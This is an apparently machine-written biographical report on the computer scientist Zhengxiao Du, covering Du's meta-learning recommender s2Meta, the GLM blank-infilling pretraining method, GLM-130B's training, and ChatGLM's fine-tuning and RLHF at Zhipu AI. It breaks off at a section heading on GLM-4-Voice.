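# Zhengxiao Du: research at Tsinghua and work on the GLM language models

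## Studies, posts and early research on recommendation, 2016-2020

Zhengxiao Du is a Chinese computer scientist who works on GLM, a family of large language models developed by the Beijing company Zhipu AI, which uses the brand Z.ai abroad. These models are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a question. Du co-leads the group behind the base models, the general-purpose networks that the company trains further into chatbots and coding tools. Until 2020, Du worked mostly on recommender systems, which choose the products or articles a user sees.

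Most of the dates below come from a CV Du wrote in about 2024 and a copy of the text of Du's personal homepage, whose latest news item is from July 2025.

| Dates | Institution | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2016-2020 | Tsinghua University, Beijing | Bachelor's degree in computer science |
| June 2017 - June 2019 | Tsinghua University | Research assistant under Jie Tang |
| September 2018 - June 2019 (CV) or June - September 2020 (homepage) | DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm | Research intern |
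| June - October 2019 | Cornell University | Research assistant under Thorsten Joachims |
| September 2020 - March 2022 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Intern |
| 2020-2025 | Tsinghua University | Doctorate under Jie Tang |
| From January 2023 | Zhipu AI | Tech lead, later co-lead of the GLM base model group |

According to Du's CV, Du ranked first among 158 students for the bachelor's degree, with a grade average of 3.91 out of 4, and received a China Computer Federation award given to 73 undergraduates nationwide. Four of the 73 were at Tsinghua, according to Du's homepage.

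The two documents give different dates for Du's internship at Alibaba. The earlier dates fit the published work better, because Du's paper with Alibaba researchers came out in August 2019 and the CV's description of the internship matches that paper. A second stay in the summer of 2020 is possible, since Du wrote a later paper with some of the same people, but neither document lists two stays.

Jie Tang appears in the table twice and was involved in several of the other entries. Tang leads the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) in Tsinghua's computer science department, received a doctorate there in 2006 and built AMiner, an academic search engine, according to Caixin Global's AI-generated summary of a company profile (2026). In June 2019 Tang and two KEG colleagues, Zhang Peng and Liu Debing, founded Zhipu AI. The three now serve as chief scientist, chief executive and chairman, according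 to Caixin's *智谱三杰* (2026) ("Zhipu's three talents"). The company started from KEG's research, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, according to a staff letter from Tang printed in 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026). TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) covered its newest model, GLM-5.4, in November. Tang both supervised Du's doctorate and co-founded Du's employer, and the homepage also names Tang as adviser for the 2020-22 internship.

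Du appears to have kept the same post in 2026. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), published in February, names Du as one of seven tech leads. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a March paper on making GLM-type models faster, lists Z.ai as Du's only affiliation. Tech Buzz China's researcher profile of 10 June, *DU Zhengxiao (杜正晓)* (2026), still lists Du as tech lead. The profile is also this report's only source for the Chinese characters of Du's name.

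### A recommender for new shopping scenarios

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, groups products under themes, such as what to pack for a journey or what to buy before a baby arrives. Each theme or promotion is a "scenario", a context in which people may shop quite differently than usual. During the Singles Day sales in November, for example, low prices lead many people to buy on impulse. A recommender that accounts for the scenario should therefore do better than one that accounts only for the customer. But most Taobao promotions end within a few days, and some within hours, before there are enough clicks to train a recommender.

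Du, then an undergraduate, was first author of *Sequential Scenario-Specific Meta Learner for Online Recommendation* (2019), which applied meta-learning to the cold-start problem. Meta-learning trains a system on many small tasks so that it learns a new task from few examples. Du's co-authors were Tang, also at Tsinghua, and Xiaowei Wang, Hongxia Yang and Jingren Zhou of Alibaba. They presented the method, s2Meta, at KDD, a leading data-mining conference.

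Cross-domain recommenders also address cold starts by transferring knowledge from a part of the shop with plenty of data, but they need many users or products common to both parts. Another option is to train a separate model for each scenario, but then someone has to tune it, and settings that suit one scenario may work badly in another. s2Meta trains a network on earlier scenarios to do this tuning.

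The recommender at the bottom of the system is a small network. Every user and every item has an embedding, a list of 64 or 128 numbers that summarises attributes or past behaviour. The network joins the two lists, passes them through three hidden layers and puts out a score f(u, i) for user u and item i. The embeddings stay the same in all scenarios. Only the weights of the layers, written θ, adapt to a new one, so the recommender can also score people and products that do not occur among the scenario's few examples. Training compares an item i that the user chose with an item i⁻, drawn at random from those the user did not choose:

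ℓ = max(0, 1 − f(u, i) + f(u, i⁻))

This loss reaches zero once the chosen item outscores the other by at least 1.

Anyone who trains such a network by hand has to choose the initial weights, the size of each update and when to stop. Du and colleagues had a second system, the meta-learner, make these choices. To train it, they took data from past scenarios and split each scenario's data into a training part and a test part. The meta-learner controlled the recommender's training on the first part, and they adjusted the meta-learner's parameters to lower the recommender's loss on the second part, averaged over many scenarios.

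All scenarios in s2Meta share the same starting weights. The idea comes from MAML, a meta-learning method that Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published in 2017. Training from these weights must quickly produce good ones from a few examples, but the starting weights themselves need not perform well in any particular scenario. Starting from random weights with so little data tends to lead to overfitting, in which the network memorises its examples and fails on new ones.

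The update rule generalises ordinary gradient descent. In gradient descent, each step subtracts from the weights a multiple of the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the multiplier (the learning rate) is usually a number that an engineer picks. In s2Meta the step is

θₜ = βₜ ⊙ θₜ₋₁ − αₜ ⊙ ∇Lₜ

where ⊙ means that the multiplication runs separately for each weight. The input gate α plays the part of the learning rate. The forget gate β scales down the old value, which helps the network abandon a poor solution instead of creeping away from it. With β fixed at 1 and α at a constant, the rule is plain gradient descent again. Both gates lie between 0 and 1, and they come from an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step the LSTM receives the current gradient, loss and weights. Different groups of weights have different controllers,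 so one layer can move while another stands almost still.

Differentiating the final test loss through all these steps would involve second derivatives, which take a lot of computation when there are many steps. MAML limited the computation by taking a single step. Du and colleagues instead dropped the second derivatives, an approximation that let them take as many steps as a scenario needed.

Choosing when to stop training is harder. The usual practice is to hold back some data and stop when performance on it declines, but a few dozen examples are too few to hold any back. Du and colleagues also found that regularisers, which penalise a model's complexity, did not prevent the overfitting. They trained another LSTM to control when training stops. It takes only the training loss and the size of the gradient as input and outputs a probability pₜ, and training stops at step t with that probability.

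Because the draw is random and its outcome is either stop or go, no derivative leads from the test loss back to the stop controller. Reinforcement learning has a standard way round this obstacle, the policy gradient: try the random choices, see how well things turn out and make the choices that paid off more likely. The reward for a step is the amount by which it lowers the loss on the test part. Added up from step t to the last step T, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

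Qₜ = L_test(θₜ₋₁) − L_test(θ_T)

which is the total improvement still to come at step t. The stop controller's parameters ω then change by

ω ← ω + γ Σₜ Qₜ ∇ ln(1 − pₜ)

with γ as a learning rate. If going on from step t lowered the test loss in the end, Qₜ is positive and going on becomes more likely in similar circumstances. If the extra steps led to overfitting, Qₜ is negative and the probability of stopping rises. (The paper's own equation has the controller's output where 1 − pₜ stands here. Its listing of the training algorithm has 1 − pₜ, the probability of the choice actually made, and that is the version that works.) The test data serve only in this training phase. In a new scenario the controller has to judge from the training loss and the gradient alone.

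### What the experiments found

Du and colleagues tested s2Meta on three datasets. The first, from Amazon's product reviews, had 1,289 scenarios, each a narrow product category. The researchers drew the categories for training and testing from different departments of the shop. The second, from the film-rating site Movielens, had 306 scenarios, each a tag that describes films. The third, from Taobao, had 355 themes, with more than 1.4 million clicks over six days of a promotion season and the users' purchases from the month before. On Amazon and Movielens, s2Meta had only 64 interactions to learn from in each scenario.

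The measure was recall, the percentage of users' later choices that the system had placed among its top 10, 20 or more items. The table gives recall for the top 20.

| Data | Best rival method | Rival's recall | s2Meta's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | EMCDR | 42.14 | 46.53 |
| Movielens | CoNet | 63.61 | 66.02 |
| Taobao | NeuMF | 25.64 | 27.11 |

s2Meta came first on every data set and at every list length. Averaged over list lengths, its relative lead over the best rival was 9.41% on Amazon, 2.87% on Movielens and 3.95% on Taobao.

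Du and colleagues built s2Meta for Taobao. On the Taobao data, NeuMF, a general recommender that ignores scenarios, comfortably beat EMCDR and CoNet, two cross-domain methods that adapt to each scenario. EMCDR reached only 20.43. Du and colleagues suggest that clicks are noisier than purchases or ratings, and that methods which adapt naively overfit to the noise. Adapting to a scenario can evidently do harm, but s2Meta adapted without losing ground and gained about one and a half percentage points.

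The size of these leads is somewhat uncertain. The results table gives one figure per method and no error ranges. Du and colleagues wrote their own versions of EMCDR and CoNet because the code was not public, though they searched systematically for good settings and gave the cross-domain methods the same data. The paper also states that s2Meta went into use in "Guess You Like", the recommendations on the front page of the Taobao app, but all its evidence comes from recorded data, with no measurements from live customers.

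The authors tested the parts of the meta-learner by disabling one at a time on the Amazon data. The complete system had a top-10 recall of 34.39. Recall fell to 33.84 with a fixed 20 steps in place of the learned stopping rule, to 33.56 with a fixed learning rate, and to 33.12 with random starting weights. The stopping rule, the most intricate part of the design, therefore contributed the least. The authors attribute this to the update controller, which can shrink its input gates when training runs too long and so has much the same effect. Even the version with random starting weights beat EMCDR, which scored 31.71, so no single part accounts for the lead on Amazon.

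Du and colleagues also traced the training of one Amazon scenario step by step. The probability of stopping rose sharply when the training loss stopped falling, by which time recall on the test data, which was not available to the controller, had already levelled off. The update controllers changed the main weight matrices early on and the bias terms, which are small constant offsets, towards the end. The controller behaved as its designers had hoped in this scenario, but one scenario cannot establish a general pattern.

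The last experiment compared two designs for the recommender. The design described above joins the user's and the item's embeddings at the start, while the other processes them separately and combines them only in the final score. Joining them first generally did better, by up to 6.71% on Taobao, but the separate design was slightly better on Amazon. The separate design also lets a shop do the item side of the computation for every product in advance. The authors named automatic choice of the architecture as their next step, but Du's later publications were on other topics.

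### Articles, knowledge graphs and fair rankings

Du was interested in learning from very few examples before s2Meta. Du's first paper, with Tang and Yuhui Ding in 2018, presented POLAR, an attention-based neural network for recommending articles to a person in the "one-shot" setting, where the system has only one example to work from. An extended version, POLAR++, appeared in a journal in 2021 and added active learning, in which the system selects the examples it learns from.

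CogKR, published in a journal in 2023, is about multi-hop reasoning over knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. In multi-hop reasoning, answering a question requires following several links, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's place of birth. The publication index dblp lists eight authors and Du's CV lists six. Several names differ, but both lists have Du first and include Yang of Alibaba.

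At Cornell, Du worked with Thorsten Joachims on learning to rank, the problem of putting search results or products in the best order. The resulting algorithm learns from implicit feedback, such as clicks, under constraints that keep the ranking fair. Clicks are biased because people tend to click on whatever is near the top. The paper, *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions*, came out in 2021 with Himank Yadav and Du as equal first authors. It uses policy gradients, the same family of techniques that trained the stop controller in s2Meta.

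### The move to language models

In September 2020 Du began the doctorate at Tsinghua and, in the same month, the internship at BAAI, a non-profit research institute in Beijing. The American company OpenAI had released GPT-3 that May, a language model that could take on new tasks from a few examples written into its input. According to Caixin Global, the release led Zhipu to commit itself to large models, and the company took part in Wudao 2.0, a project with 1.75 trillion parameters, which BAAI led. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, like the weights θ above.)

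A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A long word such as "unhelpful" might make two or three of them. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model sees a vast collection of text and learns to predict tokens that are missing or come next. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answers. For each prediction the model spreads its probability over all the tokens it knows, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the correct one:

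loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(correct token)

Here N is the number of predictions. The penalty is 0.69 when the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, and 4.61 when it gives it a probability of one hundredth. The pretraining loss is the average penalty over the pretraining text, and lower is better.

This stage produces a base model. The model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it has only been trained to fill in text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers adapt it to a particular use through fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. For a chatbot, they commonly begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on prompts paired with good responses, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to steer the model towards responses that people prefer.

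Language-model pretraining somewhat resembles s2Meta, which used one set of shared weights as the starting point for many small tasks. However, s2Meta optimised those weights specifically to adapt well, while pretraining optimises only text prediction, and the ease of adapting the resulting model to other tasks is a by-product.

Du's task at BAAI was to design the pretraining method that became GLM. A timeline in lecture slides by Tsinghua KEG (2023) dates the GLM architecture to November 2020, two months after the internship began.

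## The GLM pretraining method and GLM-130B, 2020-2022

When Du began at BAAI, developers had three main ways to pretrain a language model, and each had limitations. Google's BERT learns to restore hidden tokens using the text on both sides of each gap. This helps it classify and compare texts, but it generates text poorly. OpenAI's GPT models predict each token from the ones before it. They generate text well, but they cannot use later words when processing a word. T5, also from Google, combines an encoder that processes text in both directions with a decoder that generates text. It can handle both understanding and generation, but it needed more parameters to match the best BERT-type models at understanding text.

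In *GLM* (General Language Model), Du, Qian and colleagues (2021) set out to cover all these uses with one network and one training task. The task is autoregressive blank infilling, in which the model learns to regenerate removed stretches of text token by token. An early README for *GLM* lists the paper under its first title, "All NLP Tasks Are Generation Tasks". The paper appeared in 2022 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

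Du and Yujie Qian, then at MIT, were equal first authors of the GLM paper. Their co-authors Xiao Liu, Ming Ding and Jiezhong Qiu were, like Du, at Tsinghua and BAAI. The last two authors were Zhilin Yang, of Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and Jie Tang. Yang had been first author of XLNet, a 2019 model that also predicts missing tokens in random order, and later founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. The paper does not list individual contributions, but according to Du's CV, Du designed the algorithm.

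### How blank infilling works

GLM is a Transformer, a network that represents each token as a list of numbers and updates the lists layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from other tokens' lists to each token's list. GLM's design consists mostly of its developers' choice of which tokens can attend to which others.

GLM pretraining samples random spans of consecutive tokens, with lengths drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of three, until the spans cover at least 15% of the text. A single mask marker replaces each span, whatever its length. The resulting text is Part A. Part B contains the removed spans in shuffled order, each preceded by a start marker.

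Du and colleagues illustrate this with a text of six tokens, x₁ to x₆, from which they remove x₃ and the pair x₅, x₆. Here the shuffle has put the pair first:

| Part | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | x₁ | x₂ | mask | x₄ | mask | start | x₅ | x₆ | start | x₃ |
| First position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
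| Token to predict | – | – | – | – | – | x₅ | x₆ | end | x₃ | end |

Tokens in Part A attend to all of Part A, in both directions, but not to Part B, which contains the text to be predicted. Tokens in Part B attend to all of Part A and to earlier tokens in Part B. A single network therefore works like BERT on Part A and like GPT on Part B.

With the order in the table, the model predicts x₅ from Part A alone, x₆ from Part A and x₅, and x₃ from Part A and both of the others. Leaving out the end markers, training raises the sum

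ln p(x₅ | A) + ln p(x₆ | A, x₅) + ln p(x₃ | A, x₅, x₆)

In another round x₃ may come first, and the model then has it available when it predicts x₅. For m spans s₁ to sₘ and a random order z, the general objective is to choose the network's weights θ so as to maximise

E_z [ Σᵢ ln p_θ(s_z(i) | A, s_z(1), …, s_z(i−1)) ]

where E_z is the average over all orders. Within a span the tokens always run from left to right, so the probability of a span is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Maximising this sum amounts to minimising the pretraining loss, counted only over the missing tokens.

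BERT, by contrast, predicts hidden tokens independently of each other, so if both words of a city name are hidden, it can combine the first word of one city with the second word of another.

A Transformer has no built-in way to represent word order, so developers add position information to each token. GLM uses two numbers per token, one in each row of positions. The first is the token's place in Part A or, for a token in a removed span, the place of that span's mask. The second is zero in Part A and counts upwards within each span in Part B. The network turns each number into a vector and adds both vectors to the token's own.

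With this arrangement, the model has no information about the length of a missing span and generates text until it produces the end marker. XLNet keeps the original positions, which reveal the length, and BERT needs one mask per missing token. To fill a gap of unknown length with either model, users have to try different lengths.

T5 is the model most similar to GLM, since it also learns by filling in blanks. But T5 has a separate encoder and decoder, gives each blank its own marker, and always fills the blanks from left to right.

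### Turning other tasks into blanks

A classifier built on BERT usually gets a new output layer, which has to learn its job from scratch during fine-tuning. Du and colleagues instead rewrote classification tasks as sentences with a gap, following PET, a method by Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze. To judge whether a review is positive, they append "It's really" and a blank to it. The word "good" stands for a positive verdict and "bad" for a negative one. The probability of a positive verdict is then

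p(positive) = p(good) / [p(good) + p(bad)]

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct word. The task now has the same form as pretraining, and an answer may be several tokens long. To generate a summary or a continuation, the model takes the given text as Part A, with one mask at the end.

Training only on short gaps does not teach a model to write at length, so Du and colleagues also trained multi-task versions of GLM. Half of the training samples for these versions had short gaps and half had longer ones. In the document-level version, each longer gap was a single span covering 50% to 100% of the text, while the sentence-level version used whole sentences as the longer gaps.

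### Results and costs

The main test was SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. The table gives average scores for models with about 340 million parameters, all pretrained on Wikipedia and a collection of books.

| Model | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|
| BERT-Large, published model | 72.0 |
| BERT-Large, retrained by Du and colleagues | 71.2 |
| BERT-Large with cloze (fill-in-the-blank) fine-tuning | 73.2 |
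| GLM-Large | 77.0 |
| GLM-Large without cloze fine-tuning | 70.0 |
| GLM-Large without span shuffling | 68.5 |

GLM scored five points higher than BERT, but this lead depended on the fine-tuning method. With an ordinary classifier on top, GLM did slightly worse than the retrained BERT. When both used cloze fine-tuning, GLM led by 3.8 points, which is probably the fairest estimate of what the new pretraining task contributed.

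Removing the shuffle lowered scores on some tasks much more than on others. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the score fell from 74.0 to 54.5, close to chance. Scores on the two tasks with long reading passages barely changed. Du and colleagues do not explain the difference.

They also trained a GLM on 158 GB of text, to compare it with models trained on larger collections. It averaged 82.9, against 81.5 for RoBERTa, an improved BERT, and 81.2 for a T5 model twice GLM's size. These leads are much smaller, though GLM had half as many training steps as RoBERTa.

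GLM roughly matched specialised models at generating text. On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, it scored 45.5 on a measure of word overlap with the reference summary, against 45.1 for BART, an encoder-decoder model. On a second news dataset, BART scored 44.2 and GLM 43.8. GLM's largest lead was in filling gaps. With half of each text missing, it scored 38.7, against 34.8 for a model designed for the task.

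Combining the tasks lowered the document-level model's SuperGLUE average from 77.0 to 75.7. The model was also worse at plain language modelling, predicting text from left to right, than a GPT of equal size that the researchers had trained on the same data. With 410 million parameters, about 1.25 times as many, it came close to GPT, and with 515 million it did better. The 410-million-parameter model beat GPT when it could read the given context in both directions. The version trained only on short gaps failed at language modelling. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, was above 100, so its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among more than 100 equally likely tokens.

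Du and colleagues write in the abstract that GLM outperforms BERT, T5 and GPT given the same model size and data. Their results support this claim for BERT, but the language-modelling result does not support it for GPT. They concede in the paper that GLM cannot be compared directly with T5 because the models differ in size and training data.

### GLM-10B and P-Tuning v2

Du's CV also lists training two much larger models, GLM-10B and GLM-10B-Chinese, each with about 10 billion parameters. THUDM's *glm-10b*, the Tsinghua group's page for GLM-10B on the sharing site Hugging Face, describes a 48-layer network trained on the Pile, a large English text collection. The Chinese version was trained on WuDaoCorpora, a collection that Du had helped to compile.

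The larger model, GLM-10B, gained even more from reading context in both directions. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 72.35% with two-way reading and 67.18% without, according to THUDM's code page. Turing-NLG, a Microsoft model that reads only from left to right, scored 67.98%.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every parameter, so each new task needs its own copy of a 10-billion-parameter model. *P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021), on which Du was fifth of seven authors, kept the model's parameters fixed and trained only a few added vectors, which act as an artificial prompt. Earlier methods, including the first P-Tuning, on which Du was third author, added these vectors only at the input, while version 2 adds them in every layer. The vectors amount to between 0.1% and 3% of the model's parameters. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a GLM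 with 2 billion parameters scored 79.7 with input vectors only, 87.0 with P-Tuning v2 and 88.3 with full fine-tuning. At 10 billion parameters, the three methods scored within a tenth of a point of each other. Liu and colleagues call the method "not conceptually novel", since others had already put prompts in every layer. Their contribution was to show that it worked for smaller models and harder tasks.

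### Scaling up to 130 billion parameters

KEG began planning GLM-130B in December 2021. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, worked mainly in English and was closed to outside researchers. The group wanted an open model of similar quality in Chinese and English. It chose 130 billion parameters because a model that size just fits on one server with eight 40 GB graphics processors.

*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result. Aohan Zeng and Xiao Liu led the work, and Du was third author. The paper lists Du under model implementation, architecture and the evaluation framework, and as one of three writers of the appendix. Zeng and Liu ran the large-scale training, and Du is not listed under training stability. According to a footnote, Du did part of the work as an intern at Zhipu AI, so Du's connection with the company predates the January 2023 post.

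Training ran from 6 May to 3 July 2022 on 96 servers that Zhipu paid for, and covered 400 billion tokens, about half in each language. Blank infilling used 95% of the tokens. In 30% of those sequences the gaps were short, as in the original GLM. In the other 70% the model generated the rest of a text from its beginning, much as GPT does. The remaining 5% of tokens came from 74 datasets of tasks with written instructions.

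The team also dropped the second position number. It had adopted rotary position encoding, which rotates a token's vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, and believed that this method could not handle two numbers. Weeks into the training, the team found instructions for using it with two. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two-dimensional form returned in GLM-4.

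The hardest part was keeping the training stable. To save memory and time, the team did most calculations with 16-bit numbers, which cover a narrow range, and in a network this large some values overflow it. The loss would then jump, and sometimes it never recovered. More than 30 trial runs failed. Three changes helped most:

- **DeepNorm.** Each layer of a Transformer computes a change g(x) and adds it to its input x. DeepNorm weights the input more heavily and then rescales the sum: LayerNorm(√(2N)·x + g(x)), where N is the number of layers. With GLM-130B's 70 layers the weight is about 11.8, so a single layer alters its input only a little, and the rescaling keeps the values bounded.
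- **More precision in attention.** The scores that determine how much one token attends to another had grown too large for 16 bits. The team switched to 32 bits for the step that turns them into proportions.
- **Smaller embedding gradients.** Collapses usually came a few steps after a spike in the gradients, and the spikes mostly arose in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. The team replaced each embedding e with 0.1·e + 0.9·e and treated the second term as a constant. The sum is still e, so the predictions stay the same, but only a tenth of the gradient gets through.

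The final run had three late spikes, and shrinking the embedding gradients further got it past them.

### GLM-130B against GPT-3

| Test | GPT-3 | GLM-130B |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, % correct | 76.2 | 80.2 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects, % correct | 43.9 | 44.8 |
| BIG-bench-lite, 24 mixed tasks, no examples given | 4.35 | 13.31 |
| BIG-bench-lite, three examples given | 13.18 | 15.12 |

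These were strong results for an open model in 2022, but they are far below later ones. GLM-4-9B, with 9 billion parameters, scored 74.7 on MMLU in June 2024, according to Zeng, Xu and colleagues. GLM-130B beat GPT-3 most clearly on BIG-bench-lite when neither model was given examples, but GPT-3 had no comparable training on instructions. Most of the lead disappeared when both models were given three examples. Zeng and colleagues suggest that their instruction data, which never included worked examples, had biased GLM-130B towards answering without them.

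The team used GLM-10B to estimate how much Du's pretraining method contributed, because it lacked the resources to train a second 130-billion-parameter model for comparison. It attributed 73% of the improvement on LAMBADA and 90% of that on MMLU to the GLM objective, and the rest to the instruction data. The baseline was a GLM restricted to reading from left to right, which may do worse than a GPT trained that way from the start. The percentages are therefore better evidence that GLM needs to read in both directions than that it beats GPT's method.

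More training would probably have improved GLM-130B, since its MMLU score was still rising when the team's time on the servers ran out. In an August 2022 project post, Tsinghua University estimated that a model of this size should ideally be trained on about 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as GLM-130B had received.

GLM-130B was unusually easy to compress. Cutting its weights from 16 bits to 4 reduced the memory it needed to about 70 GB, and it ran on four consumer graphics cards. Its MMLU score did not fall, and its LAMBADA score dropped by less than a point. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, lost much of its accuracy on LAMBADA when compressed the same way.

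In November 2022, Stanford University's HELM project included GLM-130B in its tests of about 30 language models under the same conditions. Dong, one of GLM-130B's two team leads, said in a 2023 lecture, *从千亿模型 GLM-130B到ChatGLM的一点尝试* ("From GLM-130B to ChatGLM"), that the model came close to GPT-3 in accuracy and did best among models of its size in robustness and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). By March 2023, more than 1,000 institutions in 60 countries had asked to download GLM-130B.

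## ChatGLM and later GLM models at Zhipu AI, 2023-2026

KEG and Zhipu AI built GLM-130B to complete text. They had already begun training it on instructions when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and they then followed ChatGPT's example by adding SFT and RLHF. Du became a tech lead at Zhipu AI in January 2023, two months before the resulting chatbot, ChatGLM, went online.

According to Du's CV, Du built the SFT data for ChatGLM, which involved filtering prompts, annotating responses and managing the data. The CV also lists implementing and maintaining the open ChatGLM-6B models, building the pretraining corpora and evaluation framework for GLM-4, and developing GLM-4's code interpreter and function calling. Du's homepage adds that Du co-led ChatGLM's pretraining team. These are Du's own descriptions, and they can rarely be checked against the team's publications. The 2024 ChatGLM report,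 for example, lists 57 people alphabetically and does not specify what each person did.

### Training ChatGLM to converse

Zeng and colleagues say in that report that the model's developers wrote most of the first prompt-response pairs. For later models, the team combined its own annotations with data it bought from other companies. Annotators scored responses for safety, factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. The team found that prompts and conversations from real people were vital to the quality of SFT, and that templates and model-written responses were a poor substitute, but gives no measurements. After SFT, the model still refused some requests, gave some unsafe answers, mixed Chinese and English, and lost track of longer conversations. The team used RLHF to reduce these faults.

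*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes how this worked. Du was third of its eleven authors, after Zhenyu Hou and Yilin Niu, who contributed equally. The last author, Yuxiao Dong of Tsinghua, had also helped to lead GLM-130B.

The team first filtered its prompts with a classifier, which removed those that were unclear or that no model could answer, such as a request for tomorrow's lottery numbers. Annotators then saw a prompt with two responses and chose the better one, considering helpfulness and safety. This produced 221,866 comparisons. From these the team trained a reward model, a version of ChatGLM that gives a response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Its loss for one comparison is

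loss = −ln σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

where y₊ is the response the annotator preferred, y₋ is the other, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. As in the loss that Du had used for s2Meta, only the difference between the two scores matters.

People tend to prefer long, well-structured answers, so a reward model can learn to reward length instead of quality. To prevent this, Hou and colleagues grouped the comparisons by the difference in length between the two responses, then balanced each group so that the longer response won as often as it lost.

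The team then trained ChatGLM with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method like the one in s2Meta, and used the reward model to score its responses. The quantity to maximise was

R = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) − β ln[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here y_ref is a response the team had generated beforehand for the same prompt. They had to subtract its score because the reward model gave systematically higher scores on some kinds of task than on others. The last term penalizes drift from the SFT model, where π is the probability that the current model assigns to the response, π₀ is the probability that the SFT model assigns to it, and β sets the size of the penalty.

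Even with this penalty, RLHF damaged some skills. When users asked the model who it was, it called itself an AI assistant instead of "ChatGLM". It also sometimes produced invalid JSON, a data format that other software has to read. The team countered these problems by mixing in some ordinary next-token training on human-annotated answers.

Human judges compared the PPO and SFT versions of a 32-billion-parameter ChatGLM on 400 Chinese prompts. They preferred the PPO version in 30% of cases and the SFT version in 15%, and called the rest ties. The PPO version's lead was largest in creative writing (40% to 8%) and small in mathematics (16% to 14%).

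The reward model was a rough guide, agreeing with human judgements in 65% of test comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 32-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 6.37 to 6.75 out of 10, but its responses also grew from 306 to 380 tokens, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours long answers. Length cannot be the whole explanation, however, because PPO raised the 6-billion-parameter model's score from 4.58 to 4.90 while making its responses slightly shorter.

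### The small open models and GLM-4

Zhipu AI released ChatGLM-6B on 14 March 2023, the same day the full-size ChatGLM went online. The model had 6.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. According to Du's CV, the series received more than 63,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, the exam questions used to test GLM-130B, and on GSM8K, which consists of school-level mathematics problems.

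| Test | ChatGLM-6B, March 2023 | ChatGLM2-6B, June 2023 | ChatGLM3-6B, October 2023 | GLM-4-9B, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25.2 | 45.2 | 61.4 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K | 1.5 | 25.9 | 72.3 | 84.0 |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so the first model did no better than guessing. Three months later, a model of the same size matched the score of 44.8 achieved by GLM-130B, which had about twenty times as many parameters. Much of the progress probably came from more training data, since the first model was trained on about 1 trillion tokens and GLM-4-9B on about 10 trillion. The comparison is not quite even, because GLM-4-9B is larger than the others and the ChatGLM3 figures are for a base model. In the text of their report, Zeng and colleagues also give a 23% gain on MMLU from the first model to the second. This is far less than the table implies, so the two figures probably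 come from different test settings.

The corpus for GLM-4, which Du lists as Du's own work, consisted mainly of Chinese and English web pages, Wikipedia, books, code and research papers. The team removed duplicates and near-duplicates, filtered out noisy pages and gave more weight to books and Wikipedia. The team says it found no general principle for choosing data and relied on experience.

GLM-4 came out in January 2024, along with GLM-4 All Tools, a version that could browse the web and run Python code. With a Python interpreter, All Tools came within about 1.5 points of GPT-4 on three sets of mathematics problems. It scored 78% at finding information on the web, compared with 67% for GPT-4. In function calling, a model writes a function's name and input values, other software runs the function, and the result goes back into the model's input. The model also has to recognise when none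 of the available functions fits. ChatGLM3-6B did this in only 5% of test cases, compared with 88% for the chat version of GLM-4-9B.

For safety, the team removed blacklisted web pages and text with sensitive keywords before pretraining, and checked the alignment data for risky samples. A red team tried to provoke harmful answers and collected them, and annotators rewrote them for further training. The team then tested GLM-4 on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions whose authors include two GLM team members, Tang and Minlie Huang.

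| Model | Physical health | Unfairness and bias | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 96.7 | 73.3 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 92.0 | 75.0 | 87.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 94.7 | 66.0 | 87.5 |
| GLM-4 (May 2024) | 92.3 | 66.0 | 87.2 |

GLM-4 trailed the GPT-4 models by more, and more consistently, on unfairness and bias than on physical health, which Zeng and colleagues single out as its weakness. The test is limited evidence of safety because the team used Chinese questions with the most sensitive ones removed, and because a model that picks the safe answer from a list may still write an unsafe one.

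### GLM-4-Voice

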